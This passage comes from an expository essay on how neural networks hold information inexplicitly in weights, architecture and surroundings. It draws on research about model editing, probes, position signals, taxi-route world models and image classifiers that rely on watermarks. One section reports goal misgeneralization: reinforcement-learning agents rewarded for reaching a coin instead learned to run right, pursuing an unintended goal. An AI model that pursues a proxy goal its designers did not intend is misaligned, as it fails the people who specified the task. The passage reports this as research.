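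An edited model can also wrongly give its new answer when the prompt is negated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English, and then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They made 2,000 such edits on each of four datasets with nine methods, including MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once. On a version of Meng and colleagues' dataset, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the plain prompts and to 69.4% of the negated ones.

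Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the name to the new answer and largely ignores the words between them, but their own results are more mixed. On another dataset, the same method produced the new answer for 77.5% of plain prompts and only 6.2% of negated ones. Unedited language models may also handle such unfinished negative sentences badly. Better evidence of a shortcut comes from asking the model to judge a complete statement. Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, completed 93.4% of the edited sentences with the new answer, but called the resulting statement true in only 37.3% of cases.

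Large numbers of edits can also interfere with one another, as expected from the third landmark's shifted value. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effect on Llama models over long series of edits. Its own method still succeeded at least 95.5% of the time over as many as 1,301 edits. MEMIT had kept working through 2,000 edits in Liu and colleagues' experiments, probably because they had modified it to protect earlier edits during later ones. The failures are therefore due to particular methods rather than a limit on what weights can hold.

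### Splitting weights into components

Editing adds something to a network. To find out what training had already put there, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart the 67 million weights of a small language model, as we took apart the two-fact matrix, but without knowing the keys in advance.

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components. Each component responds to one feature of its input and adds one pattern to the output. In the two-fact matrix, the tower's component responds to the sum of the key's two numbers, and the gate's responds to their difference. A training procedure searches for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. It must also be possible to remove the unneeded components in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage,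 without changing the output much. Without this requirement, the procedure could create one component for every training example, producing a look-up table that reproduced all the model's outputs but revealed nothing about how the model worked.

Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) mattered at any one token. Many had recognisable functions. For example, after the text "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two components lowered this to 0.046, and the model gave higher probabilities to other kinds of closing bracket. Removing components provides stronger evidence than an edit because it disables a structure that was already in the network.

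The split is far from perfect. When the researchers kept only the components that mattered for each input, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. With a long enough search, they also found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal ruined the output. In another test, they rewrote one component by hand to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but they call the example cherry-picked, and ordinary training on 947 examples also worked, with fewer side effects.

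Larger models are harder to split into components. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each component to a feature of the model's activations, and have applied their method to a single matrix in a model with 8 billion weights. To test whether the components made sense, they showed a language model four examples that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In a model with 2 billion weights, the judge succeeded 62% of the time for their components and 20% for those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

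These methods begin to identify which rules a network executes, which the label "executed rule" leaves unspecified. Identifying the rules doesn't make them explicit representations, because no part of the network picks out a component and reads it. The best examples so far are also habits of writing, such as closing brackets, rather than facts about things like the Eiffel Tower.

### Decoding information and using it

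Researchers who study activations often use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some property from a network's activations. The probe is added to the network, and the network may not use what the probe detects. A probe that can predict whether a sentence is about Paris therefore does not by itself show that the network represents Paris in those activations.

A small network described by Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. It receives two pairs of inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether the values match in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, two units compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ and replace negative results with zero. The input (1, 0) therefore produces the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) produces (0, 1), and matching inputs produce (0, 0).

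A probe could identify from these activations, without error, which of two differing inputs was the 1. But both units have identical weights to the next layer, so that layer receives only their sum, which is 1 in either case. Swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) inside the network would therefore never change its output. The rest of the network can use the information that the inputs differ, but not which one is the 1.

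In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), Cummins and several colleagues named a general phenomenon of this kind. They define unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it can't currently exploit. This is the opposite of the cases in Cummins's 1986 paper, such as CHESS, which acts on its rule about the queen without representing it.

They raise this as a problem for *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a representation means by its function. If content depends on use, it is hard to see how content could exist that nothing uses. A street map illustrates why one might want to allow such content. A visitor who has only ever used her map to find the station can learn to find the hospital with it, because the hospital was on the map all along. Likewise, further training could make the small network distinguish (1, 0) from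 (0, 1) by changing the next layer's weights, without changing the first layer.

Geiger and colleagues, among others, tie representation to causal role, including effects on later processing. On that view, the two units don't represent which input was the 1 until something uses the difference. People who reject this view can still agree about the experiment. A probe shows that information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Even a strong response inside the network isn't enough, because later processing may cancel its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure how strongly a component responds separately from whether it matters to the output.

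### How much weights can hold

Other experiments measure how much information weights store, but not where they store it. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with randomly chosen details such as birth dates, universities and employers. A model can't guess random facts from general knowledge, so it must have stored whatever it gets right. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it needed to store, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

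Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 appearances. Marking the useful passages with a special token cut the loss to a factor of two.

Morris and colleagues estimated a higher figure in 2025, about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. They measured how much models memorise about their training data, separately from what they learn in general. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things, so the later one doesn't simply correct the earlier.

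A model with 8 billion weights can hold 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight, or 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. If the model has 32 layers and computes a vector of 4,096 numbers in each, it produces 131,072 activations for one token, which take up about 0.26 megabytes at 16 bits each. Even the lower estimate for the weights is over 7,000 times as large.

This comparison leaves out some temporary numbers inside each layer, and activations add up over a long text, so those for 10,000 tokens would fill 2.6 gigabytes. But the network computes all the activations from the text and the weights. If its vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to specify each token, so the text contains at most 170,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes. Any other information in the activations has to come from the weights.

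These figures measure information in bits, not the number of propositions stored. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits, while a university subject is one of 100 and takes fewer than 7. Leaving aside the bits needed for names, 16 billion bits could hold a billion birth dates or 2.4 billion subjects. Some propositions need no extra bits. The city where each person works depends entirely on the employer, so a model that has stored each person's employer and each company's city already has enough information to get every person's city right. Similarly, a stored birth date of 2 October 1996 is enough to establish that the person was born in October, in the 1990s, after 1995, and so on indefinitely.

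### What "most of what it knows" could mean

The claim that weights carry most of what a network knows inexplicitly can therefore mean several things. If it concerns the number of facts, we need a list of what counts as a fact. Researchers can make estimates for a fixed list, such as the entries in the public database Wikidata. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights to memorise all of Wikidata in 100 passes. But no list includes everything a model could correctly say, and the score depends on how we ask, as the reversed questions showed.

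It is still reasonable to think that most facts on any such list would be in the weights, because a prompt supplies only a few and the activations soon disappear. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that a network would encode its currently active attitudes in activations and its standing ones in weights. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude, because she has it even while asleep.

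The evidence is strongest for the amount of information. Capacity measurements indicate that the weights of a mid-sized model can hold gigabytes under good conditions, though a particular model may hold much less. No part of the model reads those weights as symbols. Even at 1 bit per weight, the model with 8 billion weights would hold 1 gigabyte, far more than any ordinary prompt.

A large store of information need not explain much of what a model does, since some of it may be unreachable or unused. It is also unclear whether an explanation of behavior can be divided into shares. If a unit multiplies an activation of 2 by a weight of 3 to get 6, it makes no sense to ask how much of the 6 is due to the weight. We can only explain differences between outputs. When the same model answers "Paris" to one question and "Berlin" to another, the weights are the same, so the difference must come from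 the inputs and the activations they produce. The difference comes from the weights when a model and its edited copy give different answers to the same question.

Tracing experiments investigate the first kind of difference and editing experiments the second, so neither can measure what percentage of a model's behavior its weights explain. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model answered far more reversed questions correctly when new facts were in the prompt than when the same facts were edited into its weights. But the model could use the prompt only because its weights already enabled it to read.

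## Experiments on architecture: what structure carries without trained weights

A model and its edited copy have different weights but the same *architecture*, the arrangement of layers and connections that engineers choose before training. The architecture is a network's closest equivalent to the order of steps in a program like the circuit tester. Researchers have tested in several ways how much it can do without trained weights.

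### Control in and around a network

Reaching layer 20 of a simple network guarantees that layers 1 to 19 have already run, though it reveals nothing about the input. Training can therefore fit the weights of layer 20 to the activations that layer 19 produces, and no activation has to indicate that layer 19 has finished.

In models that send different tokens through different blocks of weights, a small component called a router chooses the block for each token. Suppose 10% of tokens come from computer code, and the router sends 90% of these and 5% of all other tokens to block 7. Of 1,000 tokens, 90 code tokens and 45 others go there, so a token in block 7 has a 2/3 probability of being code, compared with 1/10 for tokens overall. But the router computes its choice from the token's activations, so the network probably represented the difference between code and other tokens before the routing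 happened.

Many AI agents also have control structure outside the network, in an ordinary program that calls a language model repeatedly. Suppose the program asks the model to fix a bug, runs the tests, and sends the model the error messages if any test fails. Once every test passes, the program makes a fresh call with the new code and the request "Write a short announcement and publish this version". That call contains nothing about the tests. The program could reach its publish step only if they passed, so the agent as a whole has that information, but the model has no evidence of it if a customer asks. The model might guess that the software was tested because people usually test software before publishing it, but it would make the same guess if a programmer had added a button that skips the tests. If the developer adds the line "All 212 tests passed" to the request, the information becomes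 explicit.

The best-studied control structure inside language models is the *causal mask*, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Engineers impose this rule because a model learning to predict the next token could otherwise copy that token.

### Language models without a position signal

Attention by itself ignores word order. Each token's vector produces a *query*, and every token it can draw on supplies a *key* and a *value*. The better a key matches the query, the more that token's value counts in a weighted average. This calculation doesn't use the tokens' positions. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), if a transformer with no mask or position signal accepts a string, it must also accept every reordering of that string, so it could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Engineers therefore usually add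 a position signal, such as a different vector for each position.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on English text, with and without a position signal. *Perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 13.10 without the signal, 13.05 with a learned vector for each position, and 12.51 with the best signal they tried. As a control, they trained models that fill in hidden words and have no causal mask. Leaving out the signal raised the perplexity of these models from 4.06 to 147.18.

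They also shuffled the text preceding a randomly chosen token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted that token, rose from about 4 to about 11. A model that ignored word order would have had the same loss on both versions.

A position signal still helps. Models without one were always slightly worse in these experiments, and *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that a model without one also lagged throughout training on 16 billion tokens. The paper attributes this to the limited rate at which such a model can develop positional information, which a built-in signal provides from the start.

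### How a mask turns into a number

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that one layer is enough to recover positions, by choosing suitable weights by hand. Take the sequence "[start] the dog barked", where the first item is a marker that begins every text. The proof works as follows:

1. Every token's vector includes a number that is 1 for the start marker and 0 for everything else.
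2. All keys are identical, so each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can draw on.
3. Each token averages the number from step 1. "Barked" is fourth, so it gets (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4, while "dog" gets 1/3. In general, the token at position *t* gets 1/*t*.
4. The layer writes this average into the token's vector, and the feed-forward module converts 1/*t* into *t*.

Without the mask, every token would average over all four and get 1/4, which gives the length of the text but not the position of any word.

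The next layer can use these positions to compute distances. If the token at position *t* has the query (1, −*t*) and the token at position *i* has the key (*i*, 1), their match is *i* − *t*. For the query at "barked", the match is −1 with "dog" and −3 with the start marker, so nearer tokens get more attention.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) found that some positional information is present before any training. They checked how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. In untrained models given number-reversal problems, this was true of 49% of pairs before the first layer, about chance, and 97% after it.

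This happens because neighboring tokens average over nearly the same material. If the value vectors are all at right angles to each other and attention is equal, the averages at positions 4 and 5 have a cosine similarity of √(4/5) ≈ 0.89, while those at positions 4 and 6 have √(4/6) ≈ 0.82. The pattern disappeared when the random starting weights were ten times their usual size, presumably because attention was then far from equal. The mask therefore produces the pattern only with suitable weights, although they don't have to be trained.

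### From control to explicit representation

Haviv and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. In the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers, probes could estimate positions, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. The probes were less precise later in the text, as one would expect if the model relied on something like 1/*t* for the *t*-th token. 1/4 and 1/5 differ by 0.05, while 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by about 0.000001.

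Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, and the shuffling experiment doesn't entirely rule this out. It shows that the order of words affects the model's predictions, but the model might be using only the distances between words. Kazemnejad and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models with different position signals and compared their attention patterns. The patterns in models without a signal were most similar to those in models with a signal for relative distance.

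The hand-built network is a clearer case. It can average over exactly four tokens only at the fourth position, so when that step runs, the position is control-implicit information. The position becomes explicit once the layer has written it into the token's vector, because the next layer reads it and uses it to compute distances. This is like the circuit tester writing SUPPLY OK into its memory. Information can therefore change from inexplicit to explicit during a single pass through a network, so any claim that a network has information inexplicitly should specify the stage of processing.

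The mask also matters in models that have a position signal. In many current models, this signal makes the match between a query and a key depend only on the distance between the tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that attention in three such models still varied with absolute position. One reason is that the shares of attention must add up to 1. If all matches are equally good, the token two places back gets a third of the attention at position 3 but only a hundredth at position 100. Removing the mask reduced their measure of the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. They conclude that this part of the effect lies in the arithmetic of the shares "rather than in any weight". The percentages are uncertain because removing the mask without retraining also changes the activations.

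In long texts, however, the mask alone gives only a weak signal of position. If a token at position 1,000 averages over everything before it, the result has a similarity of about 0.995 to the average ten places earlier. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, which alternate layers of this kind with layers where each token draws only on a short window of recent text. With a window of 64 tokens, two tokens ten places apart share 54 of their 64 inputs, giving a similarity of about 0.84 however long the text is. Kimi K3, a large 2026 model, has a related design.

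Dawes and colleagues found the greater similarity of nearby tokens even in untrained hybrid models, so the architecture alone makes this information available. But attention in the layers without a position signal hardly responded to it until training had adjusted their weights. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) shows theoretically that transformers with such windows and no position signal remain *Turing complete*, which means that with suitable weights and enough steps they could carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

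### Wiring that works with almost any weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, asked whether a network's wiring could contain the solution to a whole task, rather than a single rule like the causal mask. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested each design with six values of that weight, from −2 to 2. An evolutionary search kept designs that scored well on average and had few connections, then varied them by adding units or connections or by changing the function a unit computes.

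In one task, the network had to move a cart so that a hanging pole swung upright and stayed there. The table compares the best design with a conventional network by average score over 100 trials.

| | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring found by search | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Conventional wiring | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |

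The wiring clearly matters, since the conventional network was useless without trained weights. But the new design's low score of 57 shows that it still depended on its weights being consistent. Gaier and Ha explain that the design works by encoding relationships between inputs and outputs, such as pushing the cart left when it is too far to the right. The size of the weights matters little, but if some of them change sign, the network pushes the cart the wrong way.

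The method also worked on images of handwritten digits, though less well. A design with a random shared weight identified 82.0% of them on average, and training its weights raised this to 94.2%. A conventional image network with two layers identified 99.3%.

Nobody trained the weights of these networks, but their designs came from a kind of learning. For the pole task, the search kept 192 networks at a time and selected among them by score for 1,024 generations. The experiment therefore shows that a learning process can store information about a task in a network's connections instead of its weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a similar process, which leaves random weights unchanged and learns which connections to keep. The resulting networks work only with the particular random weights they came from.

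### Restoring a picture without training on others

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used a *convolutional* network, a design that engineers had already developed for images. Each unit in such a network draws on a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. They gave the network about two million random weights and a fixed input of random noise, then adjusted the weights until its output resembled one damaged photograph. The network never processed any other picture. If they stopped adjusting the weights early enough, the output was cleaner than the damaged photograph.

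To enlarge a small picture fourfold, they looked for a large picture that would match the small one when shrunk. Infinitely many pictures meet this condition, and most look like nonsense. The network's results scored 29.90 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the original, where higher is better. Ordinary interpolation scored 28.43, and a network trained on many pictures scored 32.10. On noisy photographs, the method scored 31.00 after averaging two runs, slightly below the 31.42 of an established method that also needed no training.

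They also fitted the network to a natural image, the same image with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. It fitted the natural image much faster than the other two, but given enough time it could reproduce almost anything, including an image's flaws. When they used it to restore a heavily compressed picture, the result was good after 2,400 steps, but after 50,000 the compression flaws had returned.

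"Untrained" here means only that the network had not learned from other pictures. The architecture affected which pictures the fitting process reached first, but it did not contain the restored picture, because fitting the network to the damaged photograph changed its weights.

### Transformers with random middle layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the middle layers of a transformer at their random starting weights. They trained only the input layer, which turns tokens and positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final vectors into predictions. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, these models scored 100% on each of four tasks:

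- adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, so that 150 + 100 gives 51;
- adding two ten-digit numbers;
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence;
- checking whether parentheses balance.

The width of the vectors was crucial. With only 16 numbers per vector, scores ranged from 1.3% on the remainder task to 87.3% on parentheses. *Frozen in Time* (2025), which uses random transformer layers for forecasting, suggests that width helps because a wide random layer produces so many different combinations of its inputs that a trained layer can usually construct the required output from them.

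Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random middle layers can already perform these computations, and that training only has to find a suitable way of encoding the inputs and outputs. But much still depends on finding that encoding. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy on new remainder problems was 0.4%.

Random middle layers were much less useful for storing arbitrary facts. Of 262,144 random associations, a fully trained model learned 80.5%, and one with random middle layers learned 4.5%. The fully trained model had more trainable weights, but it also stored about seven times as many bits in each. On simple children's stories, the model with random middle layers reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the fully trained model, and wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense.

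*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer whose weights are all random can reproduce a standard statistical method, which predicts a value by averaging known examples and giving similar ones more influence. The transformer needs no training, but someone has to choose the vectors in its prompt to suit both the examples and the random weights, so the facts about the examples come from the prompt. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a frozen random transformer did worse at copying and addition than frozen layers from Gemma 4, a trained language model. On a task about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, the random transformer's training loss stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps.

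### Does the network carry the proposition that images are regular?

A convolutional network restores photographs well and fits noise slowly, but this may not mean that it contains the information that images are locally regular, meaning that nearby pixels tend to be related. The network may merely suit images, as a key fits a lock without containing any information about locks.

Dretske's definition helps distinguish the convolutional architecture from the causal mask. An average over four tokens carries the information that the current token is fourth, because such an average could not occur at any other position. The convolutional architecture is the same whether the current image is a photograph or noise, so it can't raise the probability that this image is regular. Any information it carries must be about the pictures people generally use it for.

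The history of the design gives some reason to think that it does. Gaier and Ha point out that engineers refined convolutional networks for vision over decades. The engineers would probably have abandoned the design if photographs had looked like scrambled pixels, so their keeping it is evidence about photographs. Their purpose also gives a standard for judging the design wrong, as with the unprotected number in the Ariane software. On this view, the regularity of images is domain-implicit information.

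The proposition is much harder to identify, however. The results would fit "nearby pixels are usually alike", "textures repeat across a picture" or "irregular fine detail is usually damage" about equally well. Cummins's directions lead to one house in a given town, but the photographs on which the network works well don't narrow the choice to one of these statements. Ulyanov and colleagues also found that adding connections that skip layers could make the network much worse at filling in missing parts of a picture. The network's success depends on several features of its design, none of which by itself corresponds to the regularity of images.

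For these reasons, "images are locally regular" is better understood as a description of the pictures the network works well on. That description still helps to explain the network's success. There is even less reason to say that a transformer's random middle layers carry the rules of addition, since nobody selected those weights for addition.

The pole-balancing network more plausibly carries a specific piece of information. The search favored wiring that pushes the cart back towards the center because this improved the score, and Gaier and Ha could find the connections that do this. If the task had rewarded staying near the left edge, the search would have favored different wiring.

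## Experiments that change the surroundings

Cummins's directions stopped leading to his house when the town opened a new street, although their wording stayed the same. This suggests testing a system by changing its surroundings without changing the system. If it succeeds only because of some outside regularity, it should fail when that regularity changes, whereas a system that holds the information itself should adapt. A street map helps a visitor find another way if the police close a road, but it may mislead her as badly as the directions would if the town has opened a street since the map came out. The test is therefore fairest when it disrupts the usual way of using the facts without changing the facts.

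### Taxi routes through Manhattan

An experiment with taxi routes closely resembles Cummins's example. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan without ever giving them a map. They treated Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route gave an origin and a destination, then a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest", then an end marker.

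They trained separate models on different kinds of routes. One learned from 2.9 million shortest paths. Another learned from 31 million paths that were shortest after the street lengths were changed slightly to imitate traffic. The third learned from 91 million random walks, which wander before they reach the destination.

On ordinary trips, the move each model rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of its complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

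Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route did not fit the real ones. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. A map built from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone did not explain the first map's flaws.

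They also forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal move it rated least likely, while making sure it could still reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
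| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The model trained on shortest paths often couldn't recover from one wrong turn, although the streets hadn't changed and a driver who knew them could have. Every route in its training had been efficient from the start, and a single forced turn broke that regularity. The random-walk model was much more robust, but Vafa and colleagues concluded from their tests and the strange map that even it was "very far from recovering the true street map".

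### A good map and an unreliable navigator

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the random-walk model's internal activations instead of making inferences from its routes. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which left a pattern characteristic of that intersection. On new rides, they could use these patterns to identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

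The researchers tested whether the model uses these patterns by changing one and checking whether the route changed. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move south of its destination, and T is another intersection one move west of the same destination. The researchers subtracted the pattern for X from the activations and added the pattern for T. If the model uses its record of where it is, it should now go east instead of north. In 200 cases of this kind, the model chose the right move for the false position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

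To test whether the model also encoded the streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the model a move, and checked which of 4,516 patterns grew most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. They also found a pattern that indicated the direction of the destination. When they removed this pattern, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but among rides with destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

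Beckmann and colleagues found that the model, despite its good map, produces some bad routes because it misidentifies the taxi's position. It has only 1,600 numbers in which to store the patterns for thousands of intersections, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, noise can make another intersection's pattern the strongest. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real one. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

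The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. This situation is rare on rides like those in training, which typically begin nine moves from the destination. The trips behind the strange map typically began 32 moves away. On newly generated trips of that kind, this situation accounted for 5.4% of the positions but 57.4% of the illegal moves.

Vafa and colleagues had another reason to doubt the map. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. The random-walk model met this condition in only about half of the cases they tested. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs of routes, and the model had the correct shared position at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during long continuations.

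They also strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move. This raised the share of long trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two-thirds of the bad trips. With detours at 75% of moves, it raised success from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating only about a quarter of the failures. (The 63.1% comes from a larger run than the 51% in the table.) Losing track of its position therefore explains many of the model's errors, but most of the detour failures remain after this correction.

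The detailed analysis covers only the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues applied some of the same measurements to the other models and got very different results. They could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on altered shortest paths. A specially trained probe read the shortest-path model's position with 92.3% accuracy, but edits based on that probe produced the right move only 20.5% of the time. More training can't fully explain the random-walk model's better map, since the model trained on altered shortest paths had processed more text in total, about 8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion.

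Detours caused routes to fail in models with a weak map, but also caused about half the routes to fail in a model with a very good one. Failure when the surroundings change therefore does not by itself show that the information was only in the surroundings, because the system may have the information but fail to use it in an unfamiliar situation.

"Map" may also suggest too much. The pattern for the current intersection is an explicit representation, since later layers use it. The experiments show that the network turns the pattern for intersection X and the move "north" into the pattern for intersection Y, which is closer to executing a rule. They don't show a separate pattern for the fact that a street runs north from X to Y. The model could therefore explicitly represent its location while most of what it has learned about the streets remains inexplicit.

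### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the surroundings of agents that play simple video games. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training adjusts its weights to earn more reward. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

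The trained agent was good at reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple script that always moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes could therefore have been accidental, and the small difference might just reflect its skill at staying alive.

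The agent may never have had the goal "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues examined the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The part that chose actions had apparently learned "move right", while the part that estimated reward had learned something more like "be next to the end wall".

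This is good evidence that the coin had little influence on the agent's decisions. It doesn't show that the network failed to detect coins, and nobody tested whether it did by editing its activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model. The agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so it may have had a slight tendency to go for them.

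The agent is probably best described as executing a rule for moving right, which led to the coin only in levels like the training ones. "The coin is at the right-hand end" was then domain-implicit information, which became false when the researchers moved the coin. The goal of getting the coin was in the researchers' intentions and in the reward they wrote, but it need not have been in the network.

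Training rewards can leave an agent's goal undetermined in other ways. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not favored color over shape, and the agent would have behaved the same in training whichever it preferred. Its weights already gave it a strong preference for yellow, but this became visible only in the new maze.

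Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. These results show that such networks can learn to pursue the coin, but not that the original agent had learned to do so, because changing the training produces a different agent.

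An agent may also fail in new surroundings because it can no longer play well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by scoring agents on the unintended goal as well as the intended one. An agent that does badly on the intended goal but well on the unintended one has kept its skills.

Changing the surroundings may be unnecessary if the system's rule is readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. Reading the tree was enough to see that it solved its one training level without capturing the general task of reaching the goal. As expected, the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the obstacles.

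### A horse and a watermark

In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst found the explanation by having people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know. Hans then failed, because he had been responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture.

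In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar trick in an image classifier without waiting for it to fail. They compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. On horses, one scored 80.5% and the other 81.6% on a standard measure of precision, so the scores gave little reason to suspect either. They then used a method that divides a classifier's score for an answer among the pixels of the picture. The important pixels were on the horse and rider for one classifier, a neural network, but often on a copyright watermark in the bottom left corner for the other.

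They confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the watermark from a photograph of a horse, the second classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the watermark hardly changed the neural network's output for the horse photograph.

Budding writes that all the horse pictures had the watermark, but Lapuschkin and colleagues found it on only about a fifth of them. The classifier that relied on it used an older statistical method, not a neural network, and for other pictures it relied on the horse and rider or on the hurdles at riding competitions. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had gathered the photographs from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had a copyright watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection,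 so ordinary testing could not reveal the problem.

The neural network probably avoided the watermark because it had already trained on a much larger collection, which included zebras and a type of horse. But it used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes, strips of blue at the edges of the photographs. Engineers had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at their edges, which in pictures of aeroplanes usually showed plain blue sky. Changing how the engineers filled the edges strongly affected the network's answers.

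### Robots that reach for the usual place

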